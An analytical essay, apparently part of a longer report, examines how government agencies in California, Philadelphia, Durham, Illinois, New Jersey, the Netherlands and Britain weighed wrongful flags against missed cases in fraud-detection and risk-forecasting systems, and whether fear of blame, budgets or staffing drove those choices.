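The risk of unemployment insurance fraud and the blame for it both rose in California in 2020. Such fraud had been uncommon in the state's program, probably under 1 percent of claims, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a review by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan adviser. During the pandemic, criminals used stolen identities to target temporary federal benefits that lacked the state's basic checks. The state administration estimated suspected fraud at $18.7 billion in the federal programs and $1.3 billion in the state's own.

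The Employment Development Department (EDD), the agency in charge, had reason to fear criticism. Federal inspectors warned it in May about at least $1.2 billion in potential fraud, but it did not put some key safeguards in place until September and October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021). The California State Auditor later estimated that the EDD had paid $810 million on claims in prisoners' names. District attorneys publicized the prison claims in November, and they became a national scandal.

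In December the agency hired a consultant to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the agency stopped paying them without warning the claimants, who then had to prove their identity through an online service. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that 600,000 of the claims were legitimate. At least 55 percent of the flags were therefore wrong, and the people affected went several weeks without benefits. One of those cut off, Laurel Carter of Berkeley, told LAist that she had waited six weeks and borrowed money from family and friends. (LAist puts the number of suspended claims at 1.4 million.)

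A detector isn't necessarily a bad one because at most 45 percent of its flags are correct. The Bulgarian tax model in the first section was correct about 24 percent of the time at the number of audits the agency was then doing. The flags did so much harm in California because the agency stopped payments first and checked afterward. The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that the agency could have given people 30 days' notice to prove their identity, which would have required no change to the detector.

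Giving notice would also have cost money. If all of the other 500,000 claims were fraudulent and drew the state program's average benefit of about $330 a week, another 30 days of payments would have cost roughly $700 million. This is an upper estimate because some of those claimants were probably honest people who gave up or had already used up their benefits. Still, the sum is large enough that an agency could have chosen immediate suspension without considering its reputation.

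The official review doesn't name the consultant. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which the privacy group sent to the Federal Trade Commission, attributes the flags to software from Pondera, a company that Thomson Reuters bought in 2020. EDD's own *Fraud Tools Assessment* confirms that the agency began using the Thomson Reuters tool that December. California's district attorneys had recommended the vendor, according to TPG Online Daily. Choosing a tool they endorsed would be a sensible way to avoid their criticism, but their endorsement would also be a reasonable basis for the choice.

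The part a risk score played is less clear. The EDD assessment describes a product that estimates the probability of fraud and shows staff a score for each claimant, as well as alerts triggered by rules, such as when claimants share an address. None of these accounts gives the score or the rules that put a claim among the 1.1 million, so the threshold and its implied ratio remain unknown. Some of the vendor's information was proprietary, and the agency planned to renegotiate its contract to get full access. The vendor's software picked out the claims, but the agency decided that a flag was enough to stop paying a claimant.

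Fraud had surged, so the suspensions don't show that blame changed the agency's priorities. Neither does the rule change in January 2022, when the agency and Thomson Reuters adjusted the rules to affect fewer legitimate claimants. The temporary federal programs had ended by then, so an agency responding only to the risk of fraud would also have loosened its rules.

The years before the scandal are more informative. Appeal judges overturned about half of the agency's decisions that workers challenged. From 2019 to 2021 they overturned more than half, compared with less than a quarter in other states. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that improper denials cost eligible workers between $500 million and $1 billion a year. It estimates that fraud in the state's own program totaled roughly $100 million to $1.3 billion over the whole pandemic. The agency thus seems to have given wrongful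 denials too little weight long before the scandal.

The office traces this imbalance to three pressures. Employers pay higher taxes when their former workers claim benefits, and the agency treats employers as its main customers. The state also has to keep its unemployment fund solvent. These two are financial and would exist even if nobody feared criticism. The third is federal pressure to eliminate errors and fraud, which is closer to asymmetric accountability.

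Legislators also saw far less of the wrongful denials than of the wrongful payments. During the pandemic the agency disqualified 3.4 million claims, almost all because it had not received or processed identity documents in time, while each of its field offices held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 of these claimants appealed, and 78 percent of them won. The agency left these procedural disqualifications out of its reports to the legislature, which gave a total of 705,000 denials. The California State Auditor (2021) found that the agency did not measure how well any of its fraud tools worked, so it could not know whether they were needlessly delaying payments to honest people.

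The agency's fraud figures also hid some wrongly flagged claims. Its estimate of fraud in the state program counted a claim as fraudulent if the worker did not confirm their identity on request, even if the worker was honest and had given up trying.

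## Design documents that state how much each error counts

California never published the threshold behind its suspended claims, so outsiders can only guess how the agency weighed its errors. Philadelphia's probation department chose a ratio for weighing one kind of error against the other before it had a model, and the researchers who built the model published that ratio. Such a document is the most direct evidence of what an organization asked for, although it may not show the reasons.

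### Philadelphia's ten to one

In 2005 the department asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to forecast which of its roughly 50,000 probationers and parolees would try to kill someone. In 2006 the department's clients made up 22 percent of the people arrested for murder in the city and 16 percent of the victims. Most officers supervised 150 to 200 people each and saw them about once a month, so the department planned a special unit for the most dangerous clients, with fewer than 20 per officer.

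In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) describe how they got the ratio from the department's officials. The officials thought missing a future killer would be a very serious error but weren't especially troubled by wrongful flags. They thought the main loss from a wrongful flag would be the cost of extra services, which might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pressed for a number, the officials settled on about ten to one.

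The model is a random forest, several hundred decision trees that vote on each case. Each tree learns from its own random sample of past cases and sorts people by questions such as whether they are under 23. Only about 1 percent of past clients were charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. By trial and error, the researchers adjusted how many of these clients and how many others each sample contained until the model made about ten wrongful flags for every missed case.

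They then ran the model on about 33,000 cases it had not seen. It flagged 2,340 people, of whom 147 faced such a charge within two years and 2,193 did not. It missed another 198. That is 11 wrongful flags per missed case, close to the target.

But *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009), a reply to the paper, pointed out that making ten wrongful flags per missed case is not the same as treating a missed case as ten times as bad. Under the threshold formula, treating it as ten times as bad means flagging only people with more than a 9 percent chance of such a charge. Only 6 percent of the people the model flagged went on to face one, so many of them must have been below that threshold. By the officials' own weights, the model was worse than no model. If a wrongful flag counts as 1 and a missed case as 10, the model's errors add up to 4,173, compared with 3,450 for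 flagging nobody. The model does better than flagging nobody only if a missed case is more than about 15 times as bad as a wrongful flag.

The reply suggests that the officials may have set their ratio too low. Or they may have had no firm ratio in mind, since Berk and colleagues found that any ratio from 7 to 12 gave results the department could accept. Either way, the department asked for a ratio of ten, received a model that behaved as if the ratio were above 15, and found the results promising.

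### How staffing cut the ratio

In March 2009 the department began using a broader model on every new case. It sorted people into three groups, according to *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012). People were high risk if the model predicted that within two years they would be charged with murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime, moderate risk if it predicted only a lesser offense, and low risk if it predicted none.

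The department's leaders initially set the ratio for high-risk forecasts at ten wrongful flags per missed case. A model built on that figure placed far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise, which was about 15 percent of its caseload. After several more attempts, the ratio came down to about 2.6. The version installed in November 2011 produced 11,700 wrongful flags and 4,468 missed cases in the data used to build it.

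The ratio fell because there weren't enough officers. Nothing suggests that serious crime had become three-quarters less harmful in the meantime, or that the department expected three-quarters less blame for it. The fall is therefore strong evidence that resources set the balance of errors, which is one of the rival explanations. The final figure is also a poor guide to what the leaders wanted, because they had wanted a ratio of ten but didn't have the staff for it.

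They did hold to one preference, that missed cases should not outnumber wrongful flags. The department could have counted burglary and simple assault as serious offenses, or forecast five years ahead. But with room for only 15 percent of the caseload, either change might have made missed cases the larger group, so the department kept the narrower definition of danger. As a result, a burglary by someone rated low risk doesn't count as a missed high-risk case.

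The model was still in use in early 2013, when *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (Ritter, 2013) described it as a success that other jurisdictions could adapt.

### Durham's cautious and dangerous errors

Geoffrey Barnes, who had built the Philadelphia models, later developed a similar one with the police in Durham, in north-east England. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool forecast whether a suspect brought into custody would commit a serious offense within two years (high risk), a lesser one (moderate) or none (low). Its designers called an overestimate of risk a cautious error and an underestimate a dangerous one, and they weighted the tool toward cautious errors.

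Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, tested the tool on 14,882 custody records from 2013. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) reports that 25.8 percent of the forecasts were cautious errors and 11.4 percent were dangerous ones, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. The ratio was about three to one for the most extreme errors, with 332 suspects rated high risk who then committed no recorded offense and 108 rated low risk who went on to commit a serious one.

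The table compares the three models. A wrongful flag is any high-risk forecast for a person who did not go on to commit a serious offense. For the first model, a serious offense means murder or attempted murder.

| | Philadelphia murder model | Philadelphia, 2011 version | Durham, 2013 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged as high risk | 7% | 16% | 18% |
| Share of those flags that were correct | 6% | 38% | 34% |
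| Share of serious offenders caught | 43% | 61% | 53% |
| Wrongful flags per missed case | 11.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The middle column makes the 2011 version look better than it is, because the figures come from the data used to build the model. On older cases from 2001, that version identified only 35 percent of serious offenders.

The Durham tool's best-known figure is also easy to misread. University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* describes the system as 98 percent accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error. That figure covers only the suspects rated low risk, about 2 percent of whom went on to commit a serious offense. Only 12 percent of all suspects did so, so assigning low ratings at random would have scored 88 percent.

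Urwin concludes that the tool was more cautious in the test than in the data used to build it, because the overall ratio of cautious to dangerous errors had risen from 1.94. But the tool was less cautious in its high-risk forecasts. Wrongful flags per missed case fell from 2.8 to 2.2, mainly because the share of suspects who were rated moderate but went on to commit a serious offense more than doubled. Recorded violence and sexual offenses were rising at the time, so conditions differed from those in the data used to build the tool. A system's balance of errors can therefore drift from the one its owner chose even if nobody changes the settings.

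The force also compared the tool's forecasts for 888 suspects with forecasts its custody officers made in 2016 without seeing the tool's. The officers rated 6 percent of the suspects high risk and 64 percent moderate, while the tool rated 15 percent high risk. This fits Cofone and Strandburg's argument that automation moves discretion to the people who specify a system, since the specification more than doubled the share of suspects labeled high risk. Urwin suspects the officers chose moderate so often to avoid a bad mistake at either extreme, which would be a different kind of defensive decision.

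A wrongful flag could do more harm in Durham than the Philadelphia officials had in mind. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that the tool helped decide who could join Checkpoint, a program that let moderate-risk suspects avoid prosecution. A suspect wrongly rated high risk might lose that chance, although an officer could overrule the forecast. Oswald and colleagues, who include Urwin and Barnes, propose a checklist for police algorithms. Under one item, a force whose tool takes a precautionary approach to missed cases should consider its justification for doing so.

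Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that Durham stopped using the tool in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refreshing it and to meet ethical and legal requirements. In the pilot study, the tool's forecasts were right 53.8 percent of the time and the officers' 52.2 percent. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled* gives the end date as 2021 and criticizes the tool for deliberately overestimating people's risk.

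### Child deaths and a killing on bail

Illinois chose to predict the outcome that brings child protection agencies the most blame. The Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says* reports that George Sheldon took over the state's child welfare department in 2015 after a series of child deaths, and that a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback was central to the reforms he promised. Two Florida organizations, Eckerd Connects and Mindshare Technology, supplied the tool. It scored children named in abuse allegations from 1 to 100, and the department described the score as the risk that the child would be killed or severely injured within two years.

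The tool gave more than 4,100 children a 90 percent or higher probability of death or severe injury, and 369 children under nine a probability of 100 percent, according to Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017). If the numbers had been accurate, Illinois would have faced thousands of deaths and severe injuries. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) reported that the alerts overwhelmed caseworkers, yet the tool failed to predict the deaths of some children whom the department had already investigated several times. Sheldon's successor, Beverly Walker, ended the program in December 2017. She told the Tribune that it "wasn't predicting any of the bad cases", according to the Associated Press (2017).

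Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed how closely a case matched past ones, not how likely the child was to die, and that the wording on the department's screens had been confusing. If so, the scores aren't probabilities, and no one can use them to work out how much each kind of error counted relative to the other. The choice of outcome looks driven by scandal, but a child's death is also the worst harm the department exists to prevent. The simpler explanation for the program's end is that the tool didn't work, but fear of blame might also have contributed. Caseworkers had more alerts than they could act on, and an ignored alert reading 90 percent would be damning after a death.

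Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, avoided predicting deaths because they are too rare to train a model on. Its Family Screening Tool, launched in 2016, helps hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It originally predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years and whether the child would enter foster care in that time. The county dropped the prediction of repeat reports in 2018. The remaining model predicts what the authorities themselves will do, much as the British advances model predicts investigators' decisions.

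The Allegheny scores run from 1 to 20 and rank families against past cases. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor objects. A cut-off based on rank determines roughly how many families the county must investigate, but it doesn't commit anyone to a view of how bad each error is. The county held public meetings and commissioned an ethical review before launching the tool. It was still using it in 2023, when US Justice Department lawyers were looking into whether the tool discriminated against parents with disabilities.

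New Jersey changed its pretrial recommendations after a publicized killing. In January 2017, the state almost abolished money bail and began scoring defendants on their risk of missing court or being arrested again. A separate table, the decision-making framework, combines these scores with the charge to recommend release or detention. In April, a man arrested on a gun charge and released by a court days earlier was accused of shooting Christian Rodgers dead. Over the following months, the state toughened its recommendations for some gun charges, and the attorney general told prosecutors to seek detention more often.

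The timing suggests that officials were trying to avoid blame, but police and prosecutors had been complaining about the new system since it began. Officials may have concluded from several months of cases that the scores understated the danger of an illegal gun. Rodgers's mother sued the governor and the foundation behind the risk assessment. She lost, and New Jersey kept the framework.

### The case for openly unequal weights

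The designers' main defense is that the two errors do unequal harm. A missed case may mean that someone dies, while a wrongful flag means more supervision and services than a person needed, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* puts it. Equal weights would also make a model of rare crimes useless. When Berk and colleagues tried a standard method with its default equal weights, it flagged two of 30,000 people and missed 321 of the 322 who faced charges.

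They also argue that refusing to state a ratio doesn't remove the trade-off. Judges and probation officers already forecast danger by instinct, and nobody counts their mistakes. A statistical forecast, in contrast, is "transparent and debatable". The reply to their paper supports this, because its author found from the published counts alone that the model didn't match the officials' ratio. No one could have checked a judge's instinctive forecasts that way.

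A ratio of ten may be too low. Missing a future killer does extra harm only if a flag would have prevented the killing, so the estimate has to start with how often the special unit prevents killings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unit costs an extra $5,000 per person, that preventing a killing is worth $10 million, and that the unit prevents one in fifty of the killings its clients would otherwise commit. A correct flag then produces an average benefit of $200,000 at a cost of $5,000, so missing a case loses $195,000, which is 39 times the $5,000 wasted on a wrongful flag. If the unit prevents only one killing in 2,000, the average benefit of a correct flag only equals its cost, and the department has no reason to flag anyone.

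Nobody in Philadelphia made such a calculation before choosing the ratio. Berk and colleagues said it was unknown whether the services would prevent homicides and recommended a randomized trial. The officials chose ten based on how bad the errors felt, and it may have been little more than a round number for "much worse".

The officials counted the cost of the services but not the harm that closer supervision might do to the person supervised. Someone on probation can go to prison for missing an appointment, and more frequent appointments create more chances to miss one.

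### Who chose the number

The researchers in Philadelphia took the ratio from the department's officials, not from probationers or their families. In Durham the designers consulted the police. Barnes defended this arrangement to Ritter by saying that an agency's leadership "has to live with the consequences of any error". But a person wrongly labeled dangerous also lives with the consequences, usually more directly. An official who chooses a ratio based on what an error would mean for the agency is basing it on institutional risk.

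The documents don't show that the officials reasoned this way about the ratio. They cited the harm of a killing and the cost of services. Berk and colleagues did cite reputation when explaining the choice of outcome. They justified predicting homicide charges partly because homicides are "key determinants of how the Department is evaluated" and dominate public debate about crime. They also cited Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who escaped during a prison furlough and raped a woman, and whose case featured in the 1988 presidential election. They wrote that judges and parole boards had been extremely sensitive to such crimes ever since. They suggested that reliable forecasts could protect judges and prosecutors from the consequences of a missed case, which might make them less inclined to imprison people unnecessarily. Albright's findings in Kentucky are consistent with that prediction.

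Ratios for other crimes offer a rough test. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) treats a wrongful flag as twice as bad as failing to flag someone who misses a court date. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) treats a missed arrest for violent crime as eight times as bad as a wrongful flag. Both papers present their figures as illustrations that broadly match what stakeholders want, so criminal justice officials evidently don't always consider a missed case the worse error. The reversal could be because a missed court date does less harm than an assault or because it never makes the news. Harm alone is a weaker explanation for why the ratio for murder is only slightly higher than the ratio for violent crime in general, though the figures come from different projects.

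A ratio that is reasonable for one use can also be badly wrong for another. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, argue that many wrongful flags may be acceptable when a flag brings extra protection for people at risk of domestic abuse, but not when it keeps someone in jail before trial. Philadelphia nearly made a similar switch when its judges asked for the murder forecasts to help them set bail. Officials had chosen the ten-to-one ratio assuming that a wrongly flagged person would get extra services. Urwin reports that a later plan to use forecasts at defendants' first court hearings had stalled by 2016, largely because of ethical concerns.

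## Official inquiries into benefit fraud systems

The documents from Philadelphia and Durham record what the designers wanted, but little about the pressure they were under. Official inquiries can uncover more about that pressure because they can demand internal memos and question ministers under oath. But they begin only after something has gone wrong. The National Audit Office, for instance, investigates when people raise concerns with it or its wider work turns up a problem. Inquiries can therefore explain how an agency came to treat honest people as suspects, but not how often this happens or how many agencies faced the same pressure and behaved well.

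### The Dutch childcare scandal before 2013

Since 2005, Dutch parents have been able to claim a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance before settling the final amount later. In the usual account, the childcare allowance scandal began in spring 2013, when the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. Politicians demanded action, and the tax authority cracked down, wrongly treating about 26,000 parents as frauds.

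The dates in *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, don't fit well with a clear case of scandal-driven policy.

| Decision | Date |
|---|---|
| Parliament passes the benefits law without a hardship clause | 2005 |
| Tax authority starts reclaiming the whole allowance from parents who paid too little of their own share | 2009 |
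| New coalition government promises to recover all wrongly paid benefits | October 2010 |
| Minister agrees to full recovery in a prominent case | February 2013 |
| Media reveal the Bulgarian fraud | Spring 2013 |
| Tax authority sets up a team to pursue the organizers of fraud | August 2013 |
| Tax authority makes it easier to stop payments | February 2014 |

The government rejected a hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. It wanted the benefits department to operate like a machine, and exceptions would have slowed it down.

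In 2009 the authority was investigating childminder agencies that offered free childcare, although the law required parents to pay part of the cost. It asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cut the allowance to zero for parents who hadn't paid their share. He recommended reducing the allowance case by case, but called the stricter reading of the law "arguable". The authority chose the stricter reading because it believed these parents were committing fraud. It later applied the same rule to administrative errors such as a missing signature.

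Suppose a parent received €10,000 and could not account for a tenth of her own contribution. Professor Marseille, an expert witness, thought the courts would have accepted a rule that took back €1,000, but the authority's rule took back the full €10,000. This all-or-nothing rule is as much a part of the objective specification as any threshold, because it determines how much harm a flag causes. Poorer parents received larger allowances, so they also faced the largest demands.

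Fear of blame played a part before 2013, but it favored the parents. In October 2012, officials warned Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, that reclaiming everything from clients of an agency called De Appelbloesem would cost some of them as much as a normal annual salary and bring bad publicity. The officials suggested a more lenient approach, and Weekers wanted to go further by making parents pay only the contributions they had missed. That December the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld full recovery in one such case. Officials then told Weekers that the law left no alternative, and he gave way.

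Saving money seems to have mattered more in these years. Weekers testified that he took office amid deep spending cuts and that the finance minister had told a colleague to keep the childcare allowance within €2.5 billion. The coalition was also cutting the tax authority's budget.

### What the publicity about the Bulgarian gang changed

The gang had collected housing and healthcare benefits, but the response also covered the childcare allowance. Weekers visited the benefits staff and told them he had had enough. The cabinet set up a committee on fraud, led by the prime minister, Mark Rutte. His officials advised him to tell colleagues that "everything, but everything must be done to limit fraud". At the hearings, an MP suggested to Rutte that the government had reacted to incidents without a thorough analysis. Rutte answered that this was perhaps correct, but that it was also in the nature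 of politics.

The most telling change came in February 2014, when the tax authority lowered its threshold for stopping payments from serious doubt about a claim to reasonable doubt. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the benefits department, gave the inquiry two reasons for the change: his staff were under great pressure to tackle fraud, and he thought fraud was very widespread. The first reason fits the blame-avoidance explanation and the second is an honest assessment of the risk, but he may well have had both in mind.

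In the same month, senior officials discussed the new team's habit of acting against all the clients of a suspect childminder agency at once. They assumed that 80 percent of such clients were "bad" and 20 percent "good". If so, the threshold formula would have justified stopping everyone's payments even if a wrongful stop were up to four times as bad as a missed fraud. But Hans Blokpoel, the official who had presented the figures, testified that he had no particular evidence for them and had meant them as a warning that innocent people would suffer. The team decided to tell politicians about the dilemma, and this stayed on its to-do list for a long time.

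The best-known of these group actions, CAF 11, shows how wrong the assumption could be. On April 10, 2014, officials decided to stop payments to about 302 parents who used one agency. They didn't inspect the agency's records until late May, and after talking to investigators and prosecutors they concluded that there was no evidence of fraud there. By the end of 2019 the government had compensated 280 of the 287 parents it then counted in the case. Compensation doesn't prove that each claim was correct, but the share of frauds was evidently far below 80 percent.

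Officials chose these parents because of the agency they used, and the inquiry doesn't attribute the choice to a risk score. The tax authority also had a risk classification model, which learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators, and selected applications for staff to check. Its objective was therefore to find incorrect claims, whether or not anyone had lied. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an honest parent with untidy paperwork could lose as much as a fraudster. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had discriminated by using applicants' nationality, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. The parliamentary inquiry's remit left out risk profiles, and its report gives neither the model's threshold nor its error rates. The inquiry therefore offers less evidence about how anyone weighed the model's errors than it does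 for other parts of the scandal, although the model is the part most often cited as a warning about AI.

Another label, "malice or gross negligence", did more measurable damage. If the authority thought this was the cause of a parent's debt, it refused a repayment plan based on income, and the parent had to repay everything in 24 equal installments or risk losing a car or a home. Between 2012 and 2019 the authority applied the label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. The government later checked a random sample and judged 94 percent of the labels unjustified by current standards. For the whole group, that would be 23,500 to 33,000 people, which is consistent with the usual figure of 26,000. Some labels failed the check only because nobody had recorded a reason, so not all of these parents were proven innocent.

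A 2016 internal memo proposed giving this label, without any check, to everyone who owed more than €3,000, in order to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests for repayment plans. A shortage of staff would explain the proposal better than fear of a scandal. It is unclear whether anyone adopted it.

### Blame, savings and indifference in the Dutch case

Blame avoidance can't explain where the harshest rule came from, since the rule was already four years old when the Bulgarian gang made the news. It better explains why officials became readier to stop payments on weak evidence. They did so even in childcare, although the publicity revealed little about fraud there. But childcare allowance already had a reputation for fraud when Weekers took office in 2010, so the officials may have been acting partly on what they already believed.

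Weekers's resignation in January 2014 is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials feared only missed fraud. He resigned because a new rule about bank accounts had delayed payments to many people, yet within weeks officials in his former ministry made it easier to stop payments. Perhaps they thought the minister would be blamed for errors that hurt honest claimants, and they would not.

From 2013, the authority received €25 million a year for extra checks on benefits, on condition that it recouped the money each year by cutting wrongful payments. It managed the department on that basis until 2019. In late 2018, it moved staff who should have been handling parents' objections onto checks to meet the target. On her second day, the department's new director had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. The target therefore led to more flags and slowed the process that could reveal which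 were wrong.

A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), also gives money a central role, finding that budget cuts and these targets encouraged agencies to look for fraud "even where none existed". It also blames the courts and badly written laws, and says that MPs and journalists helped to drive the tough policy. The finding about MPs carries some weight because the committee's members were MPs themselves and had reason to go easy on their own chamber. The earlier committee was not asked to examine the role of MPs.

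There is also evidence of indifference. According to Blokpoel, when a taxpayer made a mistake, the same authority first asked whether it was deliberate and usually just corrected it. It didn't do this for benefit claimants. But he also said that reclaiming a whole allowance over a minor mistake had been "a major headache" for him and the authority's director general, which suggests that the people at the top weren't indifferent. Eric Wiebes, who succeeded Weekers, disputed this, saying he had read the memo he received on the subject as a warning that the authority was being too soft. Both men were testifying under oath about a disaster that happened while they were in charge, so Blokpoel had a motive to remember raising the alarm, and Wiebes had a motive to remember never hearing it.

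Blame avoidance seems to have done the most harm after the initial damage, by delaying compensation. In March 2017, a legal specialist inside the benefits department recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents, but the managers refused. The national ombudsman made the same recommendation in August. The next month, the government told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer Wiebes later called idiotic. The then junior finance minister decided on compensation only in June 2019, after the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws asked questions. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, the reasons officials gave for the delay included fear of bad publicity and of the legal and financial consequences.

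### British child benefit and the missing employment check

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A family usually has to live in the UK to qualify, but a parent who claims for a newborn may not hear from HMRC again until the child turns 16. As a result, HMRC often missed people who moved abroad without telling it. In 2024 it tried to find them using travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

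The National Audit Office investigated the program in 2026. Its report describes data matching followed by staff decisions, with no machine-learning model, but HMRC still faced the choices involved in designing any fraud detector. The Home Office compared claimants with airline records and returned the names of those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The records were unreliable because they included people who had booked a flight and then canceled, and missed the return of people who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and across the land border. The Home Office had warned that the data could not establish where someone lived.

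In the pilot, experienced staff therefore looked at payroll records before contacting anyone. They dropped the case if a claimant seemed to have kept a job in Britain. This employment check removed 12 percent of the matches. For everyone else, HMRC suspended payments immediately and asked for proof of residence. In August 2025 it began a much larger rollout without the check. The table is calculated from the auditor's counts as of April 2026.

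| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the employment check before suspension | 527 | 0 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspended, then cleared | 1,411 | 14,156 |
| Suspended, then found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Suspended, still undecided | 0 | 628 |
| Share of suspensions that hit eligible families | 39% | 59% |

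Of all the matches investigated, 54 percent were confirmed as ineligible in the pilot and 38 percent in the rollout. HMRC believes the share fell because, after the complaints began, it let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. The travel data may not have become worse at finding emigrants. The share of flags confirmed as correct depends partly on how hard an agency makes it for people to clear themselves.

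Other changes after the pilot made the checks harder for parents. The pilot's form had 14 questions, but the one HMRC sent to people who had traveled to most European countries had 73. The Home Office data also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC hadn't planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, it questioned some parents about absences that had ended before their child was born.

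The count of ineligible families is uncertain because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reported in January 2026 that about 5,600 claimants had not replied and that HMRC assumed they had left the country. Most of them probably had, but some could be honest parents who had moved house or given up, as happened with suspended claimants in California.

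### How many eligible families lost payments

Official sources give three very different figures for the number of eligible families affected. The National Audit Office's press summary said that "over 8000" eligible claimants had lost payments without warning, but its full report gives 14,156. In January 2026, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that 17,048 claimants had had their payments resumed by the end of December.

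The auditor's lower figure matches the 8,829 people in the full report whom HMRC confirmed as eligible in the ordinary way, many of them after they had sent evidence or telephoned. It leaves out another 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored because a simplified employment check, which it brought back in late October, showed that they were working in Britain. They belong in the total because HMRC had suspended their payments too. A note to the press summary itself gives the eligible share as 59 percent of the 23,794, or about 14,000 people.

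The figure of 17,048 was too high because of faulty records. HMRC had wrongly counted cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarizes a letter Marks sent to MPs in March. A table in a later letter from Marks (2026) gives the corrected figure for the end of December as 12,800. The recording error probably accounts for at least part of the difference of about 4,200.

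| Source of the figure | Date of the count | Eligible claimants |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC, original | December 2025 | 17,048 |
| HMRC, corrected | December 2025 | 12,800 |
| National Audit Office, press summary | April 2026 | over 8,000 |
| National Audit Office, full report | April 2026 | 14,156 |
| HMRC, latest | July 2026 | about 14,400 |

The last estimate is the best, and it implies that about 61 percent of the suspensions affected eligible families. The number rose slightly during 2026 as HMRC closed the remaining cases and reversed about 300 findings of ineligibility.

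The table from Marks also shows that an early count can make a program look far less accurate than it is. At the end of December, HMRC had found only 8 percent of its closed cases ineligible. Two months later the figure was 41 percent, because eligible families had replied quickly, while HMRC waited before ruling against people who didn't.

HMRC knew little about its wrongful flags at the time. Its performance measures covered losses prevented and rule-breaking found, but not what happened to eligible claimants. In January 2026 the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told an MP that HMRC could not fully separate the people cleared by the employment check from those cleared by their own evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026).

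### Why HMRC removed the check

The auditor found that HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because of a staffing problem. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff, but they weren't available in time, so it hired temporary workers. Reading payroll records takes some judgment, since a person can draw a British company pension or work for an international employer while living abroad, and HMRC thought this too complicated for new staff. This doesn't fit a simple account of blame avoidance, in which HMRC would have dropped the check for fear of missing a fraud. Staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025, and no senior official had to approve it. Nobody formally assessed the risks or considered how many wrongful suspensions HMRC was willing to accept.

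This is evidence against blame avoidance as the cause. The people at the workshop were unlikely to face a parliamentary committee over a missed fraud, and the auditor doesn't report that they discussed that possibility. They were short of trained staff and chose the easiest way to work around the shortage.

But the shortage doesn't explain everything. When complaints mounted in October, HMRC trained the same new staff to do a simplified check and had it running within about two weeks. Such a check had apparently been possible all along, and no one had thought it worth devising, which looks like mild indifference. In its own assessment before the rollout, HMRC had said that eligible families would face only a "small additional administrational burden".

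The missing check also does not account for most of the wrongful suspensions. At the pilot's rate, it would have spared about 3,000 of the eligible families. The simplified version, which was more generous than the original, eventually cleared 5,327. At least 8,800 eligible families would therefore probably have lost payments anyway, because HMRC's rule was to suspend payments first and ask questions afterward. The pilot had the same rule and suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families. HMRC concluded that the pilot had exceeded its objectives, and there was no inquiry into it.

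Suspending payments first saved little money. An average family receives about £160 a month. If HMRC had given everyone a month's notice, it would have paid about £1.5 million more to the roughly 9,300 people who turned out to be ineligible. That is 2.5 percent of the £60 million it says the rollout saved, and it could have tried to recover the money. The notice would also have let about 14,400 eligible families keep their payments while they looked for bank statements and travel tickets.

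HMRC told the auditor that it normally suspended payments immediately in similar small programs and that the pilot's high rate of ineligible claims supported doing so. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports another reason from an internal document, which said that stopping the money would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". Suspension was thus partly a convenient way to get people to answer letters.

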